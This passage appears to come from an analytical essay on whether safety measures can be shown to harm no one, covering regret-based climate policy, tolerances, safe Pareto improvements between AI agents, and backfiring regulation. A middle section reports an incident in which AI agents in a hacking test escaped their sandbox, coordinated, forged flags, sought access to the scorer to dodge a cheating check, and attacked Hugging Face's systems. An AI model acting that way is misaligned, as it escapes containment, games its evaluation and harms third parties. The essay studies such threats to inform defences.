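Rennels and colleagues used minimax regret to study how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide becomes feasible, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they found the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then tested every path in every model and calculated how far it fell short of that model's best path.

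The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths take longer, and 30% don't get there until after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of paths and models, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C.

The cuts are fast because emitting too much leads to more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path leads to about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. The worst cases come mostly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

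Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that maximises average welfare when all 100 models count equally. It decarbonises nearly thirty years later, which they attribute to maximising expected outcomes instead of avoiding regret. Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. The path with the lowest *mean* regret also decarbonises fully in 2050. Mean regret is the average of the best achievable welfare minus the path's average welfare, and the first term is the same for every path. Minimising mean regret and maximising average welfare must therefore select the same path if they choose from the same set, so the gap of nearly thirty years between them can't come from using regret. It may come from the choice of candidates, since the equal-weights path was calculated separately and was not one of the 100 candidates. The same could explain some of the gap between equal weights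 and minimax regret.

The harm from emitting too much is still a good reason for caution, whichever rule one uses. The study fixes every path at the start, so it can't show how much a government would gain by adjusting its policy as it learns.

### Using the measure only where it helps

A company that can tell which of its deployments are dangerous can switch the reviewer on only in those.

Researchers have proposed several ways to decide where to depart from the baseline. The SPIBB algorithm, described in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), departs from the baseline policy only in states with enough data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies rules for deciding which patients to treat. Its algorithm uses half of the data to find the best-performing rule and others that do almost as well. It uses the other half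 to choose one of these alternatives, and abstains for any patient whom the best rule and the chosen alternative would treat differently. A doctor or a safe default then decides.

Suppose p is either 0.1% or 2% in each of the company's deployments, and a signal switches the reviewer on only where p is 2%. If the signal is perfect and costs nothing, B is 0 in the safe deployments and +1.40 in the dangerous ones, so the reviewer passes the strict criterion.

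If the signal fires wrongly in 5% of the safe deployments, those deployments lose 0.12 per action and the other 95% lose nothing. The expected loss in a safe deployment is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 per action, so the reviewer fails the strict criterion again. But with nine safe deployments for every dangerous one, the signal raises the expected benefit per action from +0.03, when the reviewer covers everything, to +0.13.

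If the signal fails to fire in 10% of the dangerous deployments, B there falls from 1.40 to 1.26. That reduction matters, but it is not a loss against the baseline. Someone who cares only about the strict criterion would therefore accept any number of misses to avoid a single false alarm.

A simple signal is the number of harmful actions among the first 500 in each deployment, with the reviewer switched on if that number is high enough. The table does not include the work of examining those actions.

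| Harmful actions needed to switch on | Safe deployments reviewed by mistake | Dangerous deployments missed | B in safe deployments | B in dangerous deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.05% | −0.011 | +1.40 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.3% | −0.002 | +1.40 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.0% | −0.0002 | +1.39 |

Raising the threshold makes the loss tiny but never zero, because a safe deployment can always have an unlucky start. If examining each action adds a loss of just 0.001, the safe deployments are worse off even when the signal is always correct. And the agent runs without protection while the company collects the 500 actions, so protection may come too late if one of those actions does permanent damage.

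Conditional use also requires a default for when the evidence is unclear. In Petrik and colleagues' setting, the natural default is the baseline, because the company has used that strategy for some time and it works reasonably well. Auto GCAS likewise leaves control with the pilot, who can usually fly the aircraft, when its sensor data may be unreliable. For the reviewer, though, the baseline is an AI agent that nobody checks. Falling back on it when in doubt would leave the agent unsupervised in the newest and least familiar deployments. A company might sensibly keep the reviewer in those deployments until it has evidence that they are safe. It would then accept a small probable loss to avoid a large possible one, which the strict criterion does not allow.

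### Setting a tolerance

Because even a good signal leaves a small loss, an evaluator may prefer to agree on a tolerance ε and require B ≥ −ε at every point in the region. Statisticians allow a similar margin when testing whether a new treatment is no worse than an old one.

Research on safe policy improvement already allows for a limited loss. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* defines the problem with an "admissible performance loss" and a confidence level, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that, when such a loss is allowed, the new policy need not be an improvement at all. A "safe" policy in these works can therefore be one that is probably not much worse than the baseline.

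With a tolerance of 0.01 per action, the reviewer fails if the company uses it everywhere but passes if the company uses the signal that is wrong in 5% of safe deployments. This holds even if the region extends to p = 0, where the expected loss with the signal is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The company can then choose the way of using the reviewer that has the highest expected benefit among those within the tolerance. In the table above, the tolerance rules out switching the reviewer on after two harmful actions but allows switching it on after three or four.

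It should be clear what a tolerance applies to. In the 5% of safe deployments that the signal flags by mistake, the loss is 0.12, twelve times the tolerance. The reviewer passes only because the evaluator averages over the signal's mistakes. Averaging is reasonable if the mistakes are random and brief, but less so if the same deployments are wrongly flagged and keep a reviewer for years.

An expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. Losing 0.01 on every action has the same expected loss as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 on each action, but over a million actions the second leads to about 100 incidents as bad as the ones the reviewer is meant to prevent. A measure that can cause serious harm needs a separate and tighter limit on that harm, like the one LeClair and colleagues propose for recoveries that put a safe aircraft in danger. Small losses also add up across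 measures. Twenty measures that each lose 0.01 in a safe deployment lose as much in total as reviewing every action does, so the tolerance should apply to their combined loss.

No calculation can determine how large a loss is acceptable. The developer of a measure is a poor choice to set the tolerance, because a generous one makes the product look harmless. The people who bear the loss have a much better claim, and if they knowingly accept it, the objection that they did not consent largely disappears. But if each of them has a veto, the most reluctant person sets the tolerance for everyone, and it may well be zero. When there are many users, or when the losses fall on people who never chose to use the agent, a regulator is better placed to set a single figure after hearing from those affected.

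The evaluator can make this easier by reporting the measure's worst loss in the region, which is the smallest tolerance at which it passes. Readers can then compare that number with the loss they are willing to accept. If the evaluation has to end in a pass or a fail, someone should set the tolerance before the results are in. A reviewer who checks every action passes at a tolerance of 0.20 and fails at 0.19, so anyone who has already seen the results could choose the tolerance that gives the verdict they want.

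## Can a measure be built that harms no one?

A tolerance accepts a small loss that nobody has managed to remove. The strict no-harm criterion would be much easier to defend if designers could usually remove that loss, and game theorists have found ways to do this in some cases. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) develop the *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea they introduced in 2022. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A safe Pareto improvement must leave no player worse off, however the original game would have gone, and must leave someone better off in at least one case.

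Here the intervention is the change to the game, the baseline is the original game, and each point of the region is one way the players might have played the original game. Each player has their own B, which must not be negative at any point. This is stricter than requiring the sum of the players' Bs to be non-negative.

Like the strict criterion, the idea suits an evaluator who has no probabilities. Many games have several stable outcomes, and theory does not settle which one the players will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem", so they reason only about how one game's outcome corresponds to another's.

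### A safer game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give the second driver a third action, conceding. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
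| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 should never concede, because conceding gives them 0 and swerving gives them 1 or 3. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, which the players could split so that each gets 4. They may still fail to agree on that split. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and regards 4 as a loss. Even a player who doesn't expect 5 has a reason to claim they do.

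Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is a *token game*. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect of their own, but the players have committed in advance to actions and payments that depend on what was written.

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
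| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so each player's benefit is

B = (0.5v + 2.5) − v = 2.5 − 0.5v

This is 7 when v is −9, 2 when v is 1, 1 when v is 3, and 0 when v is 5. Nobody loses, whatever the players write.

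Removing the worst outcome of a game can do harm because it changes how people play. This is why it may make sense to commit to a real chance of a crash, even when the players could easily avoid one. Suppose they changed only the crash, so that it gave each player 3. Daring would then give a player more than swerving, whatever the other player did, so both would dare and get 3. A player who would have won the original game with 5 would get 2 less.

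The token game avoids this by keeping the incentives the same. In both the original game and the token game, a player should dare if the chance that the other dares is below one in six.

### The two assumptions

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about play, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider plausible in many settings. The first is that players never use a *strictly dominated* action, one that gives a lower payoff than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing conceding from the original game should therefore not change how they play it. The second is that players play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions match one to one and each player's payoffs differ only by a positive factor and a constant, here one half and 2.5.

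Both assumptions concern how much the players actually value each outcome, which the designer of the token game can misjudge. Suppose a crash is worth −20 to Player 2, but the designer thinks it is worth −9. When both players write "dare", the commitments above give Player 2 about −6.6, whereas keeping the structure would require −7.5. If Player 2 thinks there is a 9% chance that Player 1 will dare, swerving is slightly better for Player 2 in the original game, but daring is slightly better in the token game. If Player 1 does dare, Players 1 and 2 get −2 and −6.6 in the token game, compared with 5 and 1 in the original, so both are worse off despite the designer's proof that neither can be.

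### When such improvements exist

Conceding matters in the example even though nobody would choose it. Without it, the largest total payoff in Chicken is 6, and three of the four outcomes already reach that total. In those outcomes, one player can gain only if the other loses, so the payoffs 1, 3 and 5 cannot change. Any formula mv + b that leaves those payoffs unchanged also leaves −9 unchanged. Without conceding, therefore, payments between the players cannot produce a safe Pareto improvement.

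Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that token games with payments allow such a measure in exactly two cases. Both depend on the outcomes that remain after removing dominated actions. In the first case, none of these outcomes has the largest total payoff available in the full game, as in the version with conceding. In the second, some of them reach that total, and some player gets the same payoff in each one that does. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest, and the player must have at least one other payoff.

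The second situation arises if Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while Player 2 swerves, and nobody can concede. That outcome then has the largest total, 7, with no ties, and 6 is Player 1's highest payoff. Each of Player 1's payoffs, v, can be changed to 0.8v + 1.2, which raises −9 to −6, 1 to 2 and 3 to 3.6, and leaves 6 unchanged. Player 2's payoffs stay the same, so only Player 1 gains.

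Players who cannot pay each other may still be able to destroy some of their own payoff, which economists call burning money. This can help because raising one player's payoff at some outcome may unavoidably raise the other's, which would change the structure of the game unless the other player burns the excess. For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that burning money works if, for every remaining outcome, some available alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. It also works if exactly one pair of payoffs cannot be improved in this way, provided that the pair includes at least one player's highest remaining payoff and that this player's payoff is not the same at every remaining outcome. If the players have no safe Pareto improvement without burning money, burning it can help at most one of them.

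An outsider can make an improvement possible even in Chicken, without either player conceding. The players commit to both swerving whatever they write, so they never crash, and to payments that leave each with the payoff the original game would have given for what they wrote. If both write "dare", they give up 24 units to whoever holds a certain security. They sell this security before they play and share the proceeds. A buyer who expects each player to write "dare" independently one time in six would value it at 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. At that price, each player gains a third of a unit whatever they write.

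If a buyer considers every remaining outcome possible, a scheme of this kind fails only when all of those outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher total. The scheme does no harm to the players because the buyer has agreed to take a risk. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and loses the purchase price unless both players write "dare".

### How often they exist

To find out how common safe Pareto improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently from the range 0 to 1 and then checked what the players could achieve with different kinds of commitment.

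| What the players can commit to | An improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% |
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Different goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
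| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 13.3% |

The highest figure, 46.3%, rises to 51.6% if players also discard actions that do worse than a random mixture of others. But these figures assume that players know the payoffs, can make binding joint commitments, and can pay each other any amount at no cost. Random payoffs also almost never produce exact ties, and in ordinary Chicken, ties between totals rule out an improvement through payments. Real games that are symmetrical, or where players divide a fixed amount, may offer fewer opportunities for such improvements.

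Even under these generous conditions, a designer would find no improvement in about half the games. In most games where payments succeed, only one player can gain. The other loses nothing in theory, but has no reason to accept even a small cost of setting up the commitments.

When both players can gain, they may prefer different improvements. With token games and payments, their favourites differ in about 63% of the games in which both can gain, compared with about 39% without payments. They then have to bargain. If they fail to agree, they can still play the original game, much as a company using robust baseline regret can keep its current policy.

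Payments could also make the AI reviewer harmless to every kind of deployment. In the company where 90% of deployments tidy spreadsheets, the web users could pay the spreadsheet users the 108,000 units they lose and still be 32,000 ahead. With 95% spreadsheets, the web users would gain only 70,000, too little to cover the spreadsheet users' loss of 114,000. So when full compensation is possible, the strict criterion leads to the same decision as weighing gains against losses. But a company that knew which users to compensate would do better to switch the reviewer off for them, so compensation is more useful for measures that everyone must share.

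### Surrogate goals and renegotiation

Much of the interest in safe Pareto improvements comes from people who worry about conflict between advanced AI systems. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems. For example, two AI systems might each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. The agenda describes mechanisms that would make the resulting conflict less harmful without requiring the systems to agree on a fair split.

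One mechanism is a *surrogate goal*, a new goal given to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner cares about. Suppose criminals threaten to delete a company's records unless its negotiating agent pays them. The company could make the agent care about a worthless file as much as it cares about the records. If the file is slightly easier to delete than the records, the criminals will threaten the file instead. If the agent refuses to pay and they carry out the threat, the company loses nothing of value.

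For this to work, the agent must give in to threats against the file as often as it would have given in to equally credible threats against the records. If it gave in less often, the criminals would go back to threatening the records. If it gave in more often, the company would pay more ransoms.

Another mechanism is *renegotiation*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies it in games between computer programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two people's AI assistants arrange a meeting.

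| | Payoff to first person | Payoff to second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant has a default program, which might have it insist on its own person's favourite slot. A renegotiation program checks whether the other assistant also has a renegotiation program. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the two programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out, and otherwise they follow their defaults. Two assistants that would each have insisted on their person's favourite slot can therefore agree on slot 3, and each person gets 1 instead of 0.

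For any given pair of defaults, renegotiation leaves both players at least as well off, so it is a safe Pareto improvement. But players might still refuse to use it for fear of weakening their bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will always prefer some renegotiation program if the player favours renegotiation when the expected payoff is the same either way and is certain that others won't punish renegotiation. Not punishing it means that a program that doesn't end up renegotiating with the player's program responds to it exactly as it would have responded to the player's default.

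They also partly solve the problem of choosing among improvements. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each person is guaranteed a payoff of 1, which is what slot 3 provides.

These results assume an idealised setting where programs read each other's code precisely and players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni lists several open problems in the agenda, including whether the results still hold when one side commits first. He also says that an algorithm in the earlier work needs changing because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

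### Bargaining harder because failure costs less

Renegotiation improves on whatever the defaults would have produced, but knowing that it is available can change the defaults. Suppose that, without renegotiation, the second assistant would have accepted slot 1 to avoid getting nothing, for payoffs of 3 and 1. If both assistants are known to renegotiate disagreements to slot 3, the second can insist on slot 2 at no risk, because slot 3 is worth as much to its person as slot 1. The first assistant insists on slot 1, so they renegotiate to slot 3, and the first person gets 1 instead of 3.

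Let p be the pair of defaults the assistants would have used without renegotiation, p′ the pair they use when they expect it, and f the addition of renegotiation. The theorem guarantees that f(p′) is at least as good for everyone as p′. Here p′ yields payoffs of 0 and 0, while f(p′) yields 1 and 1. But the baseline is p, which yields 3 and 1, and the theorem doesn't cover how f(p′) compares with p.

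The agenda describes two properties that could prevent this. An agent has *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made had the other side not taken part in the mechanism. It has *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

The meeting example has participation independence, because the assistants submit their programs at the same time and neither can adjust its demand to the other's choice. It lacks foreknowledge independence, because the second assistant would have accepted slot 1 if it had known that no renegotiation would follow. DiGiovanni gives a similar case, in which an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not. If the other side doesn't take part and demands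 half, the two end up in conflict when they would otherwise have reached a deal.

DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and says that the precise argument for it is less clear than the one for participation independence. But foreknowledge independence is more relevant to a claim of no harm, because it involves comparing an agent that can count on the mechanism with one that can't, which is close to comparing the intervention with its absence.

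### Promoting a mechanism that harms no one

The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and to persuade developers to keep that option open. The Center acknowledges in its agenda that such efforts "could have large and negative off-target effects", even if keeping the option open is good in itself. Partly for this reason, it focuses on clear mistakes in reasoning and avoids trying to change how models bargain in general.

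One of the agenda's examples shows how side effects could arise. A developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that, if a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, this rule would prevent the surviving system from adopting a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans, and expects it to add very little risk of misalignment. But a system could wrongly conclude that the exception applies, or use it as an excuse to change its values in other ways. A proof that surrogate goals harm no player would still be correct, because it covers only the mechanism, not the effects of changing a developer's rules to allow it.

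An evaluator applying the strict criterion to such a campaign would therefore have to treat the campaign as the intervention. B would then include changes in training, in developers' rules and in what agents expect of each other, and nobody has proved that B is never negative.

### Preventing an attack by any kind of agent

Some guarantees rule out a particular disaster without claiming that nobody is worse off. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) proves several such guarantees, using an attack by AI agents in July 2026 as his example.

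OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness and capture a secret string called a flag. Graber, drawing on OpenAI's account and an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents gained internet access from their sandbox, coordinated on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 1,206 agents in the data published with the review, 684 have a recorded attack.

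Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to forge the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get flags. But they had read the published description of the test, which said that a grader would check whether an agent had used the intended weakness. Graber argues that they attacked because they expected to fail that check. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. The version of the test that OpenAI ran did not include the check, so the attack did not benefit them.

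Graber models the decision as a *mean field game*, in which a large number of similar agents each respond to what the whole population does. An agent with a forged flag gets full marks if nobody checks where the flag came from and nothing if somebody does. Attacking gives it a chance to alter the evidence, but also a risk of being caught. At any moment, attacking is worthwhile when

π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

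| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the probability that agents assign to the check |
| ψ | the rate at which a single attacker succeeds in altering its own record |
| a | how quickly attackers find a method that works for everyone |
| ε | how much an agent cares about the benefit to the others |
| M | the share of all the agents that are on the message board |
| η | the rate at which attackers expect to be caught |

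The left-hand side is what the agent can gain by attacking if the check exists, and the right-hand side is what it risks by attacking if there is no check, since it would then have received full marks without attacking.

If π is 0, the left-hand side is 0, so no agent attacks. This holds at every value of ψ, a, ε and η, and an evaluator doesn't have to know what the agents are like. For other beliefs, Graber finds the threshold by setting the two sides equal at M̄, the highest value that M reaches:

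π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄)

No agent attacks if π is at or below π\*\*, which is 0.25 when η = 0.5, ψ = 1 and εaM̄ = 0.5. If π is above η/(η + ψ), which is one-third for the same values, every agent attacks at some point.

The result for π = 0 is as general as the strict criterion, because it covers every combination of the agents' parameters. But the evaluator could bring π down to 0 only by convincing the agents that nobody will check for cheating. Graber objects that "not knowing whether they cheated defeats the purpose of running the exercise".

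That objection is also why the theorem does not show that the announcement does no harm. Suppose the test is worth V to the company and an attack would do damage C. If the agents would otherwise have attacked, the announcement's benefit is C − V. If they would not have attacked, its benefit is −V, because the company has spoiled its test without preventing an attack. In the example, every π between 0 and 0.25 is in the harm region, even though the announcement guarantees that no attack occurs at any point.

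### Other ways to prevent the attack

Graber prefers to make the record impossible to alter, so that ψ and a are both 0. No agent then attacks at any π below 1, as long as agents see some risk in attacking. He admits that this is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only thing an attack can achieve in his model. But an unalterable record lets the company keep a credible test. It requires engineering work to secure the logs and tightly limit permissions. If the agent would never have attacked, that work is wasted, just as review is wasted on an agent that does nothing harmful, so the measure may need a small tolerance to pass.

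The company can also raise η, for instance by planting decoy credentials that alert it when an agent uses them. The η needed to deter every agent is

η = π(ψ + εaM̄) / (1 − π)

With the same ψ and εaM̄ as before, this is 1.5 if π is 0.5 and 13.5 if π is 0.9. The more firmly agents believe in the check, the more certain they must be that the company will catch them. The company would have to estimate the agents' beliefs and abilities to know whether it had done enough, so this approach lacks the generality of the other two.

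### How well the model fits the incident

All these results are about Graber's model, which did not reproduce the timing of the real attack. For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to about 92% over roughly 13 hours, during which the attackers made several discoveries, including a way to read files on Hugging Face's systems.

Graber tried to generate the discoveries within the model by assuming that they come faster when there are more attackers. In the simulations with substantial participation, the attackers' capabilities typically reached the halfway point 20 hours after the jump in participation they were supposed to explain. This is partly because agents in the model prefer to wait for others to make discoveries, whereas in the actual incident about a dozen coordinators and the agents they directed made the discoveries.

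The model fit much better once Graber supplied the times of six discoveries as data and let the agents hold different beliefs about the check. It then matched five of the six features he was trying to explain, missing only the final level of participation. At one of its best settings, the agents do not influence one another, so the record is little evidence that interaction between agents drove the rise in participation.

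The theorems concern whether agents attack, not when, so the poor timing doesn't contradict them. But it does limit how far an evaluator can rely on them, because the model leaves out the coordinators whose discoveries made the larger attack possible. The model also assumes that agents attack only to protect their scores. An agent that wanted something else from Hugging Face's systems could attack even if π were 0 or the record couldn't be altered.

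## Why and where safety measures backfire

Most safety measures lack the kind of guarantee that a safe Pareto improvement offers, so it matters how often they do harm. If they do harm only in rare cases, the strict no-harm criterion rejects useful measures for little reason. But if harm is common, an evaluator who checks only a few favourable cases will often approve a measure that leaves many deployments worse off.

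So far the reviewer has done harm only by blocking work and taking time for reviews. A measure *backfires* when safety is lower with it than without it. Even someone who cares only about safety then has a reason to reject it.

### A minimum standard that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between two firms. A *developer* builds a general-purpose AI model, and a *specialist* adapts it for a field such as medicine or law and brings the result to market. The developer moves first and raises the model to safety level β0. The specialist can then raise it further, to β1. Safer products earn more, and the firms share the revenue. Before either firm invests, a regulator may announce a minimum safety level for the developer's model, for the specialist's product, or for both. In the simplest version of the game,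 the profits are

developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c0 and c1 set the cost of investing. Because costs rise with the square of the investment, each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm invests in safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns about 0.188.

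The regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, although it already reaches 0.5. The rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would add its usual 0.25 and stop, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.4 or abandon the product, and it complies because it still makes a small profit at 0.4. The developer then collects half the revenue from a product at 0.4 and has no costs, which gives it 0.2. That is more than it earned before, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

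| Minimum for the specialist's product | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Change in safety (B) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | – | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.297 | 0 |

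Laufer and colleagues say that a game exhibits backfiring if there is some minimum θ above zero for which

β1\*(θ) < β1\*(0)

where β1\* is the final safety level when both firms do what is best for themselves. They prove that every game of this form has such a minimum, as long as each firm gets some share of the revenue.

To see why, suppose the minimum is a tiny amount ε below the unregulated safety level and the developer cuts its investment by 2ε. It had already invested up to the point where the last bit of safety cost as much as it earned, so the cut saves about 2δrε. Without the minimum, final safety would fall by 2ε and the developer would lose 2δrε in revenue, so it would gain nothing. With the minimum, final safety can fall by only ε, so the developer loses only δrε, half of what it saves, and makes the cut.

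Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring also occurs in a longer version of the game, which adds the product's performance as a second attribute. This holds provided that investing in one attribute doesn't make the other so expensive that a firm would choose only one. The theorem as printed sets the minimum just below the developer's own investment, but the proof is written for a minimum just below the final level. Only the second reading fits the example, since a minimum of 0.24 would change nothing.

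### When a minimum cannot backfire

Regulation cannot backfire if the minimum for the final product is at or above the unregulated safety level, because any product on sale is then at least as safe as before. It also cannot backfire if the regulator sets a minimum only for the developer, because there is nobody earlier in the chain who could respond by doing less. And it cannot backfire if the firms would invest nothing in safety without regulation, because their investment cannot fall below zero.

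The theorem shows that a harm region exists in every such game, but not that it is large. In the example, minimums below 0.375 have no effect, those between 0.375 and 0.5 lower safety, and those between 0.5 and 2 raise it. Above 2, the firms give up and there is no product. So about 6% of the minimums from 0 to 2 lower safety, 19% have no effect and 75% raise it. The harm region is smaller when the developer gets less of the revenue. If its share is 10%, only minimums between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire.

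Regulators don't pick minimums at random, though. A regulator that looked at current products and allowed a margin of 10% would choose 0.45, which is in the harm region. A single minimum for several fields can also be strong in one and weak in another. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, three specialists in different fields face the same minimum, and safety falls in two of the fields.

In the model, the remedy is to regulate both firms and require more safety than they would otherwise provide. If the developer's model must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each firm invests 0.5 and earns 0.25, up from 0.188, and the product is twice as safe. Regulation is needed to make these investments binding. If the firms only promised them, then once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5, and the developer would earn only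 0.125.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only game, slightly higher safety minimums for both firms always increase both firms' profits, because each firm pays only for its own small extra investment but shares the revenue from both. When the game also includes performance, they prove this only if safety and performance interact weakly enough. They suggest that this result may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

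All of this is theory, with no data on real firms. The model has one developer and, in the proofs, one specialist, so it leaves out competition. It also assumes that adapting a model never makes it less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. But the mechanism does not seem to depend on those details. It needs only a party that contributes to safety, sees that someone else must make up any shortfall, and keeps some of the savings.

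### Measures that postpone failure

A measure may also do harm by delaying an accident until the accident is worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so anyone who cares about her should refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

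1. *Certain Failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting Worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common Decency*: we shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The conclusion of their argument is that we should not provide the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, whereas a measure that keeps an AI system running may give developers time to make it more powerful.

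Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* reject Certain Failure. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety measures only make disasters rarer, the system will be more powerful when the next one happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this claim because every safeguard relies somewhere on fallible people or devices, and because preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and later lapses would be worse.

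*Mitigators* accept that failure will come but want to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles and may also change when failures happen. For example, if damage grows with the square of time, a failure equally likely in year 1 or year 9 does 41 units of damage on average, whereas a certain failure in year 5 does 25. They concede that their argument does not apply to some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall.

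*Holists* say that what happens before and after the first failure also matters. A serious failure may teach developers something, or AI may do enough good beforehand to outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This assumes that people learn nothing from one climb that changes the next, which holists who stress learning deny. On the benefits of AI, Cappelen and colleagues say only that the calculation is very uncertain.

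### Which premise carries the conclusion

The conclusion depends mainly on Getting Worse. Anyone who ranks their options by how powerful AI will be at its first failure needs only the Comparison premise to decide against safety measures. Certain Failure matters because it is the main reason to accept that ranking. A measure that can prevent failure altogether may be worth having even though it makes any failure that still occurs worse.

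Suppose a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on, and only the first failure counts. Suppose also that a safety measure cuts the annual risk of failure from 20% to 5%.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
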